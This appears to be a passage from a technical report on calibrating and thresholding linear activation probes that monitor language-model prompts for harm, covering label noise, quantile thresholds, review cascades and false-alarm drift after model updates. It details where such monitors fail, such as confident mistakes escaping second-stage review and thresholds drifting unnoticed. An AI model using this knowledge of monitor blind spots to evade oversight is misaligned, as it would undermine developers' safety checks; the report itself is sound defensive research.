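Calibration sets are often balanced, while in real traffic perhaps one prompt in 1,000 is harmful. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a prompt is harmful are the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how much more often harmful prompts have such an activation than harmless ones do. If only the share of harmful prompts changes, the second factor stays the same. The calibrated logit then moves by the change in the log odds, which is log(1/999) − log 1, or about −6.9:

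| Calibrated score, balanced set | Logit | Shifted logit | Score at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.20 | −4.71 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −2.31 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 2.30 | 0.91 |

With Platt scaling, the developer makes the correction by subtracting 6.9 from b. Temperature scaling has no b, so the developer has to subtract 6.9 after dividing by T. The correction starts from the share of harmful cases in the calibration set, because the training set's share doesn't matter once a held-out set has fixed a and b.

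The shift gives an accurate probability only if the original logit is calibrated. In Sur and Candès's simulation, a score of 0.9999 corresponded to a true frequency of 0.98. Shifting the logit of 0.9999 gives a probability of 0.91, but shifting the logit of 0.98 gives about 0.05, so about 19 in 20 alarms with a raw score of 0.9999 would be false.

Label noise makes this range very hard to calibrate. Scores of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by a factor of more than five after the shift, but at a flip rate of 10% they correspond to recorded frequencies of 0.892 and 0.899. Even with a thousand calibration cases at each score, the standard error of each frequency would be about 0.01, which is larger than the difference between them. The noise correction also has to come before the shift. Correcting a q of 0.85 gives a p of 0.94, which the shift reduces to 0.015, whereas shifting q directly gives 0.006.

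Collecting noisy labels from real traffic doesn't solve the problem. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful, annotators with a 10% flip rate would label 90 of them as harmful, but they would also label 9,990 harmless prompts as harmful, so fewer than 1% of the "harmful" labels would be right.

The shift of −6.9 fails if the prompts themselves change along with their frequency. Suppose the harmless calibration prompts were everyday questions, but real users also ask about computer security, so that harmless prompts reach a certain score twice as often. The odds that a prompt with that score is harmful are then half what the correction gives. The factor will be different at other scores, so no single shift can fix the error. New kinds of attack similarly change how often harmful prompts reach each score. The share of harmful prompts may also be unknown, or jump during an attack, and a factor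 of two in that share moves the logit by 0.69. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calls the match between calibration and deployment cases transport, and notes that more calibration data doesn't guarantee it.

A drop in AUROC reveals such a change, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common harmful cases are. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on questions in the style of an American medical exam, then tested them on an Indian one. Half the statements were correct in both test sets, yet the AUROC fell from an average of 0.775 to between 0.52 and 0.60. Platt scaling on the new questions could recalibrate the scores by pulling them towards 0.5, but the probe would still hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

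## Which threshold rules depend on the scale of the scores

A monitor only has to decide whether to raise an alarm, so it doesn't always need accurate probabilities. Suppose longer training multiplies every logit by 10 and leaves the hyperplane where it was. How much this changes the alarms depends on how the developer sets the threshold:

| Threshold | Effect on which prompts set off an alarm |
|---|---|
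| A score of 0.5 | None |
| Another fixed score, such as 0.9 | The monitor flags nearly the same prompts as it would at 0.5 |
| A score calculated from the costs of errors | The same as for any other fixed score |
| Two fixed scores, such as 0.1 and 0.9, with a review of the prompts in between | Few prompts reach the review |
| The threshold with the lowest cost on a validation set | None, if the developer finds it again for the new scores |
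| A quantile of the scores of harmless prompts | None, if the developer computes it again |

A threshold of 0.5 does not depend on the scale of the scores, because scaling the logits moves no prompt across it. It is also the default in scikit-learn. According to scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, the default is most likely not the best choice when one kind of error is worse than the other.

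### The cost rule

Let c_FP be the cost of a false alarm and c_FN the cost of missing a harmful prompt. If a prompt is harmful with probability p, an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_FP, and staying silent has an expected cost of p·c_FN. The alarm is cheaper if

p > c_FP/(c_FP + c_FN).

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to predict the class with the lowest expected cost. If a missed attack costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. As a logit, the threshold is log(c_FP/c_FN), or −2.20 in this case. (Correct decisions can have costs too, for instance if a person reviews every alarm. The developer then subtracts the cost of a correct silence from c_FP and the cost of a correct alarm from c_FN.)

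The rule compares a probability with a ratio of losses, so it goes wrong if the score isn't a probability. In Sur and Candès's simulation, a score of 0.99 corresponded to a true frequency of 0.85, and by symmetry a score of 0.01 corresponds to 0.15. With a threshold of 0.1, which treats a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor raises no alarm for a prompt that scores 0.01. The expected loss, measured in false alarms, is then 0.15 × 9 = 1.35, compared with 0.85 if it had raised one. The right threshold for these raw scores is about 0.004.

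If a false alarm is instead nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.9, but only 69% of prompts with that score are harmful. Raising an alarm at that score has an expected loss of 2.8 misses, compared with 0.69 for not raising one. An overconfident probe therefore raises too few alarms when the threshold is below 0.5 and too many when it is above 0.5.

At a flip rate of 10%, scores calibrated to the noisy labels never fall below 0.1, so a threshold of 0.01 would flag every prompt. The equivalent threshold is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.108.

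*On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) points out that the cost rule is optimal on average when scores are calibrated. But *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) stresses that calibration controls only averages. In the earlier example, a thousand prompts all score 0.75, but half of them each have a 0.95 probability of being harmful. At a threshold of 0.8, the monitor flags none of the prompts, although flagging that half would be justified.

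*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a single threshold requires only an estimate of the probability at that threshold, since the order of the scores determines the decision in every other case. Calibration over the whole range becomes useful when the share of harmful prompts or the relative importance of each kind of error changes, because the developer then knows where to move the threshold.

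### The band of moderate scores

A prompt whose activation lies at a distance r from the hyperplane has a logit of ‖w‖r or −‖w‖r. Its score is between 0.1 and 0.9 if the logit is between −2.20 and 2.20, which means that

r < 2.2/‖w‖.

Moderate scores therefore occupy a band around the hyperplane that gets thinner as the weight norm grows. Suppose that the distances of new prompts from the hyperplane, with a minus sign on the harmless side, follow a standard normal distribution. Different thresholds then flag these shares of all prompts:

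| Weight norm | Half-width of the band | Score above 0.5 | Above 0.9 | Above 0.99 | Above 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.044 | 50% | 48% | 46% | 43% |
| 500 | 0.0044 | 50% | 49.8% | 49.6% | 49.3% |

At a norm of 5, a developer who gets too many alarms can remove almost two thirds of them by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99. At a norm of 50, the same change removes about 7% of them. To flag 18% of prompts, as the 0.99 threshold does at a norm of 5, the developer would need a threshold at a logit of 46, where the score differs from 1 by about 10⁻²⁰.

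### Monitors with a second stage

Many monitors pass uncertain cases to a larger model or a person. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the cheapest thresholds for such a system, assuming that the scores are calibrated and the review makes no mistakes. If a review costs c_R, it is cheaper than silence when p > c_R/c_FN, and cheaper than an alarm when p < 1 − c_R/c_FP. In the paper's example, which predicts heart failure, the system refers patients with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.8. These limits fit a missed case that costs as much as 20 reviews and a false alarm that costs as much as five. (If reviews are so expensive that the first limit isn't below the second, the ordinary cost rule applies and nobody gets a review.)

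With fixed limits, fewer prompts reach the larger model in the second stage as the weight norm grows. In the model used for the last table, 34% of prompts score between 0.1 and 0.9 at a norm of 5, but only 3.5% do at a norm of 50. The probe's confident mistakes fall outside the limits, so the larger model never checks them.

In the 100-prompt example, when new prompts have random values on the private coordinates and the probe is trained to t = 1,000,000, the logits of new harmful prompts have a mean of 12.4 and a standard deviation of 8.6. Those of harmless prompts have a mean of −12.4 and the same standard deviation. About 7% of prompts score between 0.1 and 0.9, and they include only about 40% of the probe's mistakes. If the developer first divides the logits by 3.0, the best temperature for clean labels, 24% of prompts score in that range, and they include about 80% of the mistakes. Reviewing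 every prompt with a raw logit between −6.6 and 6.6 gives the same result.

Kramár and colleagues choose both limits on validation data, so their methods don't depend on the scale of the scores. In the simpler method, the prompted language model reviews every prompt whose logit is within δ of the probe's threshold, and they vary δ from zero to infinity. Doubling all the logits would double the threshold and every useful δ, so the language model would review the same prompts.

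Kramár and colleagues' better method uses only the order of the logits. It starts with a policy that sends every prompt to the language model, then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, counting the lowest logits as harmless and the highest as attacks. At each step it takes prompts from whichever end adds less error per call saved. This gives a range of policies with different costs, some of which require choosing at random between two pairs of thresholds. Kramár and colleagues prove that the policy with the lowest error needs no random choice. They prefer this for security, because an attacker could resubmit a prompt until a random policy let it through.

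The cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide. The best policy sent 8% of prompts to Flash according to the main text, but about 3% according to an appendix.

### Quantile thresholds

A developer can also set the threshold by choosing a false-positive rate, without using costs or probabilities. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 1% of held-out harmless prompts exceed.

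This rule doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. If g is strictly increasing, then z > t exactly when g(z) > g(t). Replacing every logit z with g(z) therefore moves the threshold from t to g(t), and the monitor flags the same prompts. Temperature scaling, Platt scaling with a positive slope, and the sigmoid are all strictly increasing.

The developer has to recompute the threshold after retraining. Suppose the logits of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 2.15, so that 1% of them exceed 3. If retraining doubles the logits and the threshold stays at 3, about 5% exceed it.

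A quantile threshold also can't correct the errors that long training introduces into the probe's direction. In the 100-prompt example with random private values, a probe trained to t = 1,000,000 needs a logit threshold of about 7.6 for a 1% false-positive rate, and it then catches only 71% of harmful prompts. A probe stopped at t = 1 catches practically all of them at the same false-positive rate.

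The harmless prompts used to set the threshold must come from outside the training set. In the same example, every training prompt labelled "harmless" has a logit of −13.2 or lower by t = 1,000,000, because the probe has memorised its label. New harmless prompts have a mean logit of −12.4. A threshold at the highest of those training logits would flag 54% of the new prompts.

Something similar may have happened in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026), which tests probes on instructions to robots that imply harm without stating it. The probes' thresholds come from harmless instructions for the training tasks. With a threshold of only 0.0009, a probe on the model Prismatic flagged 6 of 10 harmless instructions for a task left out of the training set.

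### Ties from rounding

Quantile thresholds need distinct scores, but rounding turns very high scores into exactly 1. The logit at which this starts depends on the number format and on how the software computes the sigmoid:

| Number format | Logit above which the score is exactly 1 |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 16.6 to 17.3 |
| 16-bit (half precision) | 7.6 to 8.3 |
| bfloat16 | 5.5 to 6.2 |

Bfloat16 is a 16-bit format that many language models use. It trades precision for range, so the only scores above 0.99 it can store are 0.9922, 0.9961 and 1.

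In the example with a threshold at 7.6, between 1.5% and 1.8% of harmless prompts would have a bfloat16 score of exactly 1. No threshold on these scores can give a false-positive rate of 1%. An alarm at "1 or higher" exceeds the target, and an alarm at "higher than 1" never goes off. The developer can avoid this by computing the logits in 32-bit arithmetic and setting the threshold on them directly. (Computing the logits in bfloat16 would help less, since neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart.)

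When ties are unavoidable, the monitor should raise an alarm only for scores strictly above the threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows that the guarantee on the false-positive rate then still holds, although the actual rate may be well below the target. The audit behind that paper first recorded the comparison as "at or above", but correcting it changed no decisions because no test score equaled a threshold.

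### Averages over tokens

Some monitors score every token and combine the results. If a monitor averages the token scores, the scale of the logits affects the ranking of texts. Suppose text A has four tokens with logits 4, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4, and text B has four with logits 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and −0.4:

| Weights | Mean token score, A | Mean token score, B |
|---|---|---|
| w | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 10w | 0.26 | 0.72 |
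| Limit for very large weights | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the original weights, A ranks higher because of its one very suspicious token. With large weights, each token score is close to 0 or 1, and the average is the share of tokens on the harmful side of the hyperplane. A token barely past the boundary counts as much as one far beyond it. A quantile threshold can't correct this, because the larger weights have changed the order of the texts.

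Averaging the logits avoids the problem. A's mean logit is 0.70 and B's is 0.125, and multiplying the weights by 10 multiplies both means by 10, so A still ranks higher. The linear probe of Kramár and colleagues applies the sigmoid only once, to the average logit. Scores based on the highest token logit or the highest average over a window of tokens also keep their order. Attention probes are an exception because they weight the tokens by a second set of learned weights. If those weights grow, the average moves toward the logit of the token with the largest attention weight.

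### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m held-out harmless prompts. This looks safe, but with few prompts the highest score may be quite low. Let t be the score that exactly a share α of all harmless prompts exceed. The threshold has a false-positive rate above α only if all m scores are below t. For independent prompts, the probability of this is (1 − α)^m, so to keep it at or below δ we need

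(1 − α)^m ≤ δ, or m ≥ log δ/log(1 − α).

For a false-positive rate of 5% with 95% confidence, α and δ are both 0.05 and m is 59. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, extend the argument to thresholds at the second-highest score, the third-highest and so on. A threshold at the r-th highest score fails only if fewer than r of the m prompts score above t, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that. At 95% confidence the smallest possible m is:

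| False-positive rate | Threshold at the highest score | At the second-highest | At the third-highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

A rate of 0.1% requires at least 2,995 prompts. The method assumes nothing about the distribution of the scores, and Tong and colleagues note that the scores don't have to be calibrated.

The guarantee reduces detection of harmful prompts. A threshold at the highest of 299 harmless-prompt scores has an average false-positive rate of only 0.33%, so it is usually stricter than the target and misses harmful prompts that a 1% threshold would catch. Using more harmless prompts reduces this loss. With 10,000, the certified threshold for 1% flags about 83 of them (0.83%).

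Without the guarantee, the developer would let through 1% of the set, or 100 prompts. Tong and colleagues tested this simpler method at a rate of 5% on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 cases per class. The true false-positive rate was below 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation did no better. The error matters less in a large set. With 10,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the true rate usually lies between 0.8% and 1.2%.

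The prompts must be independent of each other, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten examples. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* therefore counts the highest score from each task or request as one case. Three of its four test settings had 69, 100 and 372 harmless cases for calibration, and the 5% thresholds were the highest, second-highest and twelfth-highest scores, respectively. The fourth had only 23, fewer than the 29 needed for even a 10% threshold, so the procedure set no threshold. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and its false-positive rate of zero doesn't measure the quality of the probe.

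### Harmful prompts in the harmless set

A quantile threshold uses the labels of the calibration set only to pick out the harmless prompts. If some of those prompts are in fact harmful, they tend to have the highest scores and push the threshold up. Suppose harmless logits follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful ones follow the same distribution shifted up by 3. A developer who aims for a false-positive rate of 1% gets:

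| Harmful share of the "harmless" set | Threshold | Actual false-positive rate | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 0.4% | 63% |
| 2% | 3.11 | 0.09% | 45% |
| 5% | 3.84 | 0.006% | 20% |

There is a simple limit behind these figures. Let ε be the harmful share of the set, and suppose that its harmful prompts score like any others. The threshold lets a share α of the whole set exceed it. If the monitor catches a share D of harmful prompts, then εD of the set is both harmful and above the threshold, so εD can't be more than α, and

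D ≤ α/ε.

At α = 1% and ε = 5%, the monitor catches at most 20% of harmful prompts, however good the probe is. Errors of this size are realistic, since *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate that about 5% of labels in real-world datasets are wrong. In a balanced set with a flip rate of 10%, a tenth of the prompts labelled "harmless" are harmful, and a 1% threshold catches at most a tenth of harmful prompts. If annotators instead miss a fifth of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, the threshold catches at most about 6%.

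Small certified sets are especially fragile because a single prompt can set the threshold. Suppose the 299 "harmless" prompts come from a population in which 1% of prompts are harmful, and every harmful prompt outscores every harmless one. The set then contains three harmful prompts on average, and the highest-scoring of them sets the threshold. The monitor catches only about 32% of harmful prompts on average, despite the perfect ranking.

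*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem and proposes a correction. In this report's terms, one of its examples has two classes only 2 standard deviations apart, and 15% of the set recorded as harmless is harmful. With a target false-positive rate of 5%, the threshold is 2.52 instead of 1.64. The true false-positive rate is then about 0.6%, and the monitor catches 30% of harmful cases instead of 64%.

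Their correction also uses the cases recorded as harmful. Let a₀ and a₁ be the shares of the recorded harmless and recorded harmful sets that exceed a threshold. If m₀ and m₁ are the shares of truly harmless cases in those two sets, the true false-positive rate is

a₀ − (a₁ − a₀)(1 − m₀)/(m₀ − m₁).

The developer lowers the threshold until this estimate reaches the target, with a margin for sampling error. In the example, m₀ is 0.85 and m₁ is 0.15, and the right threshold flags about 14% of the recorded harmless set.

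The formula needs m₀ and m₁, and overestimating the label noise sets the threshold too low. Yao and colleagues found that even estimates that are right on average don't keep the false-positive rate below the target with high probability. They therefore ask experts for a noise level that is almost certainly below the true one. This recovers only part of the lost detection, but the guarantee on false positives holds.

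Unfiltered traffic needs less correction if harmful prompts are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% threshold hardly moves, but a 0.1% threshold would move noticeably. A filter that removes everything suspicious before the threshold is set also removes harmless prompts with high scores, so the threshold comes out too low and the monitor raises more false alarms than planned.

### Thresholds in published monitors

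Published monitors often set their thresholds at a quantile of the scores. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) sets each monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The pool excludes conversations flagged as toxic, very long messages, duplicates and anything that matches the probes' training data. It is large enough to estimate a 1% rate well, but removing the toxic conversations may have lowered the thresholds slightly.

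Detection depended heavily on the chosen false-positive rate. In one test, the linear probe missed 338 of 344 requests at a rate of 0.1%, 270 at 1% and 107 at 10%.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* also aims for a 1% false-positive rate, but sets each threshold with only 40 to 47 harmless instructions. In practice, this puts the threshold just above the highest-scoring harmless instruction, and the paper calls the resulting detection rates indicative only. Even if the instructions were independent and held out, a sample this small could show only that the false-positive rate is below 6 to 7%, at 95% confidence.

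Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity 2. Because they search over all thresholds, the scale of the logits doesn't matter. The weights apply to error rates, not individual errors. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate makes one missed attack count about 100 times as much as one false alarm.

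They also report results with a weight of 1 on missed attacks. For the linear probe, the false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts fell from 1.05% to 0.06%, but the share of short attacks it missed rose from 14% to 30%. They sometimes used a metric with a hard limit on the false-positive rate, but found its sudden jumps too confusing.

This search needs held-out data as much as a quantile does. When the probe fits the training set exactly, every threshold between the highest negative score and the lowest positive one gives zero training error, so training error can't be used to choose between a strict threshold and a lenient one in that range.

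Fixed cut-offs are more natural when a monitor predicts a quantity with its own units. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a random forest, an average of many decision trees, to predict how often a partly trained model gives misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate is above 6%. A cut-off of 5% did slightly better on the selection metric, 93.6% against 93.4%, but 6% gave a lower miss rate. The cut-off is meaningful only if the predictions have the right scale. If they were all twice as high, the monitor would flag models whose original prediction was just over 3%.

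## Whether a fixed threshold keeps its false-alarm rate

A quantile threshold gives the intended false-positive rate only while harmless prompts score as they did when the developer set it. Two studies from 2026 test whether they do. One applies fixed thresholds to new cases, and the other keeps the probe and threshold fixed while the language model changes. In both, the false-positive rate is sometimes far from its target.

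### Fixed thresholds on new cases

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets thresholds on calibration data to give false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, then applies them to test cases in four settings. The monitors predict whether an input is high-stakes, whether Llama-3.2-3B will refuse a request, whether an agent in the AgentDojo test environment will carry out an instruction planted in a tool's output, and whether a browser agent will fail its task. Some monitors use only the visible text, some use only activations, and joint monitors use both.

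| Setting and monitor | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detected, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detected, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs, joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64% | 2.3% | 74% |
| Refusals, joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 72% | 9.1% | 78% |
| AgentDojo, text only | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, last-token activation | 0.803 | 0% | 5% | 18.7% | 53% |
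| AgentDojo, joint | 0.799 | 0% | 3% | 20.0% | 58% |
| AgentDojo, mean activation | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |

(The table leaves out the browser setting, where the procedure set no threshold. Its activation monitor had an AUROC of 0.874.)

In the first two settings, the joint monitors miss about a third of the positive cases at the 5% false-alarm target. For refusals, the thresholds' margin for sampling error explains little of this, since removing it would have raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 72% to 75%. Activations were still useful, since the text monitor alone caught only 38% of the positive cases on high-stakes inputs.

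A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate depends on the few negative cases with the highest scores, which have little effect on AUROC. An exploratory test on the refusal data shows that AUROC and detection at a fixed threshold can move in opposite directions. Training the activation monitor only for false-positive rates up to 10% lowered its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised detection at the 10% target from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. At the 5% target, the same idea lowered detection from 72% to 57%.

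The gap is widest on AgentDojo, where the monitor that averages activations over all tokens has an AUROC of 0.922 but detects none of the 38 positive cases at the 5% target. Its AUROC is calculated on single attempts by the agent, but a case consists of up to ten attempts at the same task, and the threshold has to be above the highest-scoring safe attempt in most of the cases.

### One attempt or a whole task

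An agent may try a task several times, and each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. If every safe attempt sets off an alarm with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one false alarm in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the false-alarm rate is 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one false alarm per task is 23% over five independent attempts, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. A developer who wants a rate of 5% per task over ten independent attempts needs a rate of about 0.5% per attempt.

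Attempts at the same task are probably not independent, so the false-alarm rate per attempt doesn't determine the rate per task. With a 5% rate per attempt and ten attempts at each task, the rate per task is 5% if the same tasks set off an alarm every time, and 50% if no task sets off more than one alarm.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* avoids this error by setting its thresholds on the highest score among each calibration case's safe attempts. Its false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% at a target of 10% must therefore have another cause. These rates come from the text, last-token and joint monitors, so the cause isn't specific to activations. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the last-token monitor would have only a 0.17% probability of raising false alarms on 14 or more of the 75 test cases. The two sets contain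 different user tasks, and the monitors apparently score the test tasks higher.

At the 5% target, all the correct alarms from the three main AgentDojo monitors came from tasks in Slack, a workplace chat tool, as did both of the text monitor's false alarms. The text monitor's false-positive rate was 14.3% on those tasks and 2.7% overall, so a different mix of tasks could change the overall rate even if the monitor stayed the same.

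The AgentDojo test had 38 positive cases, fewer than the 40 the study had required in advance, so the study labels it as having insufficient support. The 95% interval for 14 false alarms in 75 cases runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, and detecting none of the 38 positive cases is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. The test covered only one type of attack and used activations from one layer of one model. The choice of ten attempts per case also matters. When the study recomputed the joint monitor's 10% threshold for one, three and five attempts, the false-positive rates were between 10.6% and 11.8%. But this analysis came after the main results, and the test with one attempt had only 34 negative cases.

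### Updating the model under a fixed probe

Developers also replace the language model itself. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, train linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set a threshold that flags 1% of harmless prompts, and then apply both unchanged to a newer version of the model. They test 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, two of them on a second dataset, which gives 18 combinations of update and dataset. They split the harmless prompts 1,000 times into one group for setting the threshold and another for testing it.

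The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells and fell by more than half in one. These are some of the results:

| Update | Ratio of false-positive rates | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
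| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1% → 42.7% | 0.909 → 0.913 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last post-training step | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio is an average over the 1,000 splits, so it isn't exactly 15.12/1.01.) No cell's AUROC changed by more than 0.0058. After the last update, the monitor caught half as many harmful prompts as before, but its AUROC had fallen by only 0.004.

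Checks of ranking therefore miss this problem. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) counts a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure. None of the 18 cells meets either criterion. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports AUROC changes between −0.011 and +0.010 when probes from four base models are applied to their distilled successors. Shire and Kim point out that, at their default threshold, those probes flag more harmless prompts that sound harmful.

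Ranking gets worse after some updates. Duan tested fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and found a drop of 0.05 or more in 43% of cases, compared with 1.9% after quantisation (storing the weights with less precision). Shire and Kim found much smaller drops in their LoRA experiments and couldn't explain the difference.

Shire and Kim's results don't show which kinds of update are riskiest. Eight of the ten large increases in false-positive rate came from the first half of the study, where most updates turned a base model into an instruct model and both versions read the raw prompt. In the second half, the instruct models read prompts in their chat format, and three updates changed that format as well as the weights. When Shire and Kim repeated the second half using the activation at the last position instead of an average over tokens, none of the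 nine false-positive rates doubled, and three fell by more than half. The repeat also used a different layer and penalty, but the direction of the drift clearly depends on more than the update itself.

### Shift and spread of the harmless scores

Shire and Kim explain most of the changes with two numbers, the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Their model shifts each old score by the change in mean and scales its distance from the mean in proportion to the change in standard deviation. It then counts how many of the resulting scores reach the old threshold.

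For scores that follow a normal distribution, the effect is easy to calculate:

| Change in harmless scores | Rate at the old 1% threshold | Rate at the old 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% |
| Mean up by 0.5 standard deviations | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Mean up by 1 | 9.2% | 26% |
| Mean up by 1, spread up by 20% | 13.5% | 30% |
| Mean down by 1 | 0.04% | 0.4% |

A shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in the harmless scores raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 15% if their spread stays the same. If the harmful scores shift by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change. The table also shows that the same shift multiplies the false-positive rate by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the 1% rate by nine but the 5% rate by only five. In the study, the Mistral update in the first row multiplied the false-positive rate by 17.4 at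 the 1% threshold and by 5.2 at the 5% threshold.

Before the second half of the study, Shire and Kim registered predictions for this model on 63 combinations of update and layer. The model came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for a model with only the shift. Many of these rates hardly changed, which makes them easy to match. Among the 22 that did change, the full model came that close for 77% and the shift alone for 41%. The model calculates the false-positive rate on a set of prompts from scores measured on those same prompts after the update, so it explains the change but doesn't forecast it.

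*Continual Calibration* (2026) found a similar pattern without probes, in the language model Pythia-1.4B as it was fine-tuned on a series of tasks. The paper measured coverage, or how often the set of answers that pass an old threshold includes the right one. Changes in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variance in coverage changes, while changes in accuracy explained 18%.

### Resetting the threshold

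A developer who has kept the harmless prompts that set the old threshold can easily correct it without new labels. The developer runs those prompts through the new model, scores them with the old probe and takes the new 1% quantile as the threshold. In the nine cells of the first half, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

The same prompts also show whether a repair is needed. The test compares how many of them reach the old threshold before and after the update. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, it detected 94% of the cases where the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and gave a false warning in 11% of the others. A rule based on Duan's two AUROC criteria detected only 2% of those changes.

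Resetting the threshold doesn't improve the probe. After the largest increase in false alarms, the monitor caught 79.1% of harmful prompts, but only because it flagged so many prompts of every kind. With the threshold reset, it caught 35.1%, slightly less than the 39.6% before the update.

Other repairs were less reliable. Duan recommends mapping the new model's activations back onto the old ones, which restored ranking in every case that needed it. When Shire and Kim tried this on their updates and LoRA experiments, AUROC stayed high, but the false-positive rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind of map and 13 of 27 with another. They also tried keeping the share of alarms in unlabelled traffic constant. This worked while harmful prompts stayed at 1% of traffic, but when they rose to 5%, they used up most of the allowed alarms, and the false-positive rate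 fell to between 12% and 31% of its target.

### Why a large weight norm cannot cause the drift

An overconfident probe might seem more likely to suffer from this drift, because its logits are so large. But a quantile threshold grows by the same factor as the logits, and this keeps the alarms the same after an update too. If the update changes a prompt's activation from x to x′, the monitor raises an alarm when

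w·x′ + b > t.

Multiplying w, b and t by the same positive number doesn't change which prompts meet this condition. Two probes with the same hyperplane and the same target rate therefore drift by the same amount, even if one has weights a hundred times as long. Temperature scaling can therefore neither cause the drift nor prevent it. (Rounding and averages over token scores remain exceptions.)

The average shift gives the same answer. If an update moves harmless activations by d on average, their mean logit changes by

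w·d = ‖w‖‖d‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the shift and the probe's weights. The standard deviation of the logits is also proportional to ‖w‖. Dividing the shift by the spread, as the last table does, removes the weight norm, and only the direction of w remains.

With longer weights, the same change in activation moves the logit further, so a model update can damage the calibration of an overconfident probe's probabilities much more than it affects the probe's alarms. Shire and Kim don't measure this, since they use "calibrated" to mean that the threshold has its intended error rates. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports a case where calibration suffers more than ranking, though the language changes rather than the model. It trains probes on English problems to predict whether a model will succeed. In other languages,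 these probes still rank problems usefully, but their probabilities are much worse than those of probes trained on the language in question.

Shire and Kim's results also show that the false-positive rate can drift even when the weight norm is small. They chose the penalty by AUROC on held-out prompts, which gave C = 0.001 or 0.003 for their probes, including the one whose false-positive rate rose to 15.12%. Both values penalize the weights far more strongly than scikit-learn's default of C = 1. With 3,200 training prompts, the bound from the section on ridge penalties limits the weight norm to about 2.1 at C = 0.001, compared with 67 at the default.

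### Could a direction fitted to noise be less stable?

The weight norm cancels, but memorising wrong labels changes the direction of the weights, which does not cancel. Memorisation could therefore cause both overconfidence and drift, even though neither causes the other.
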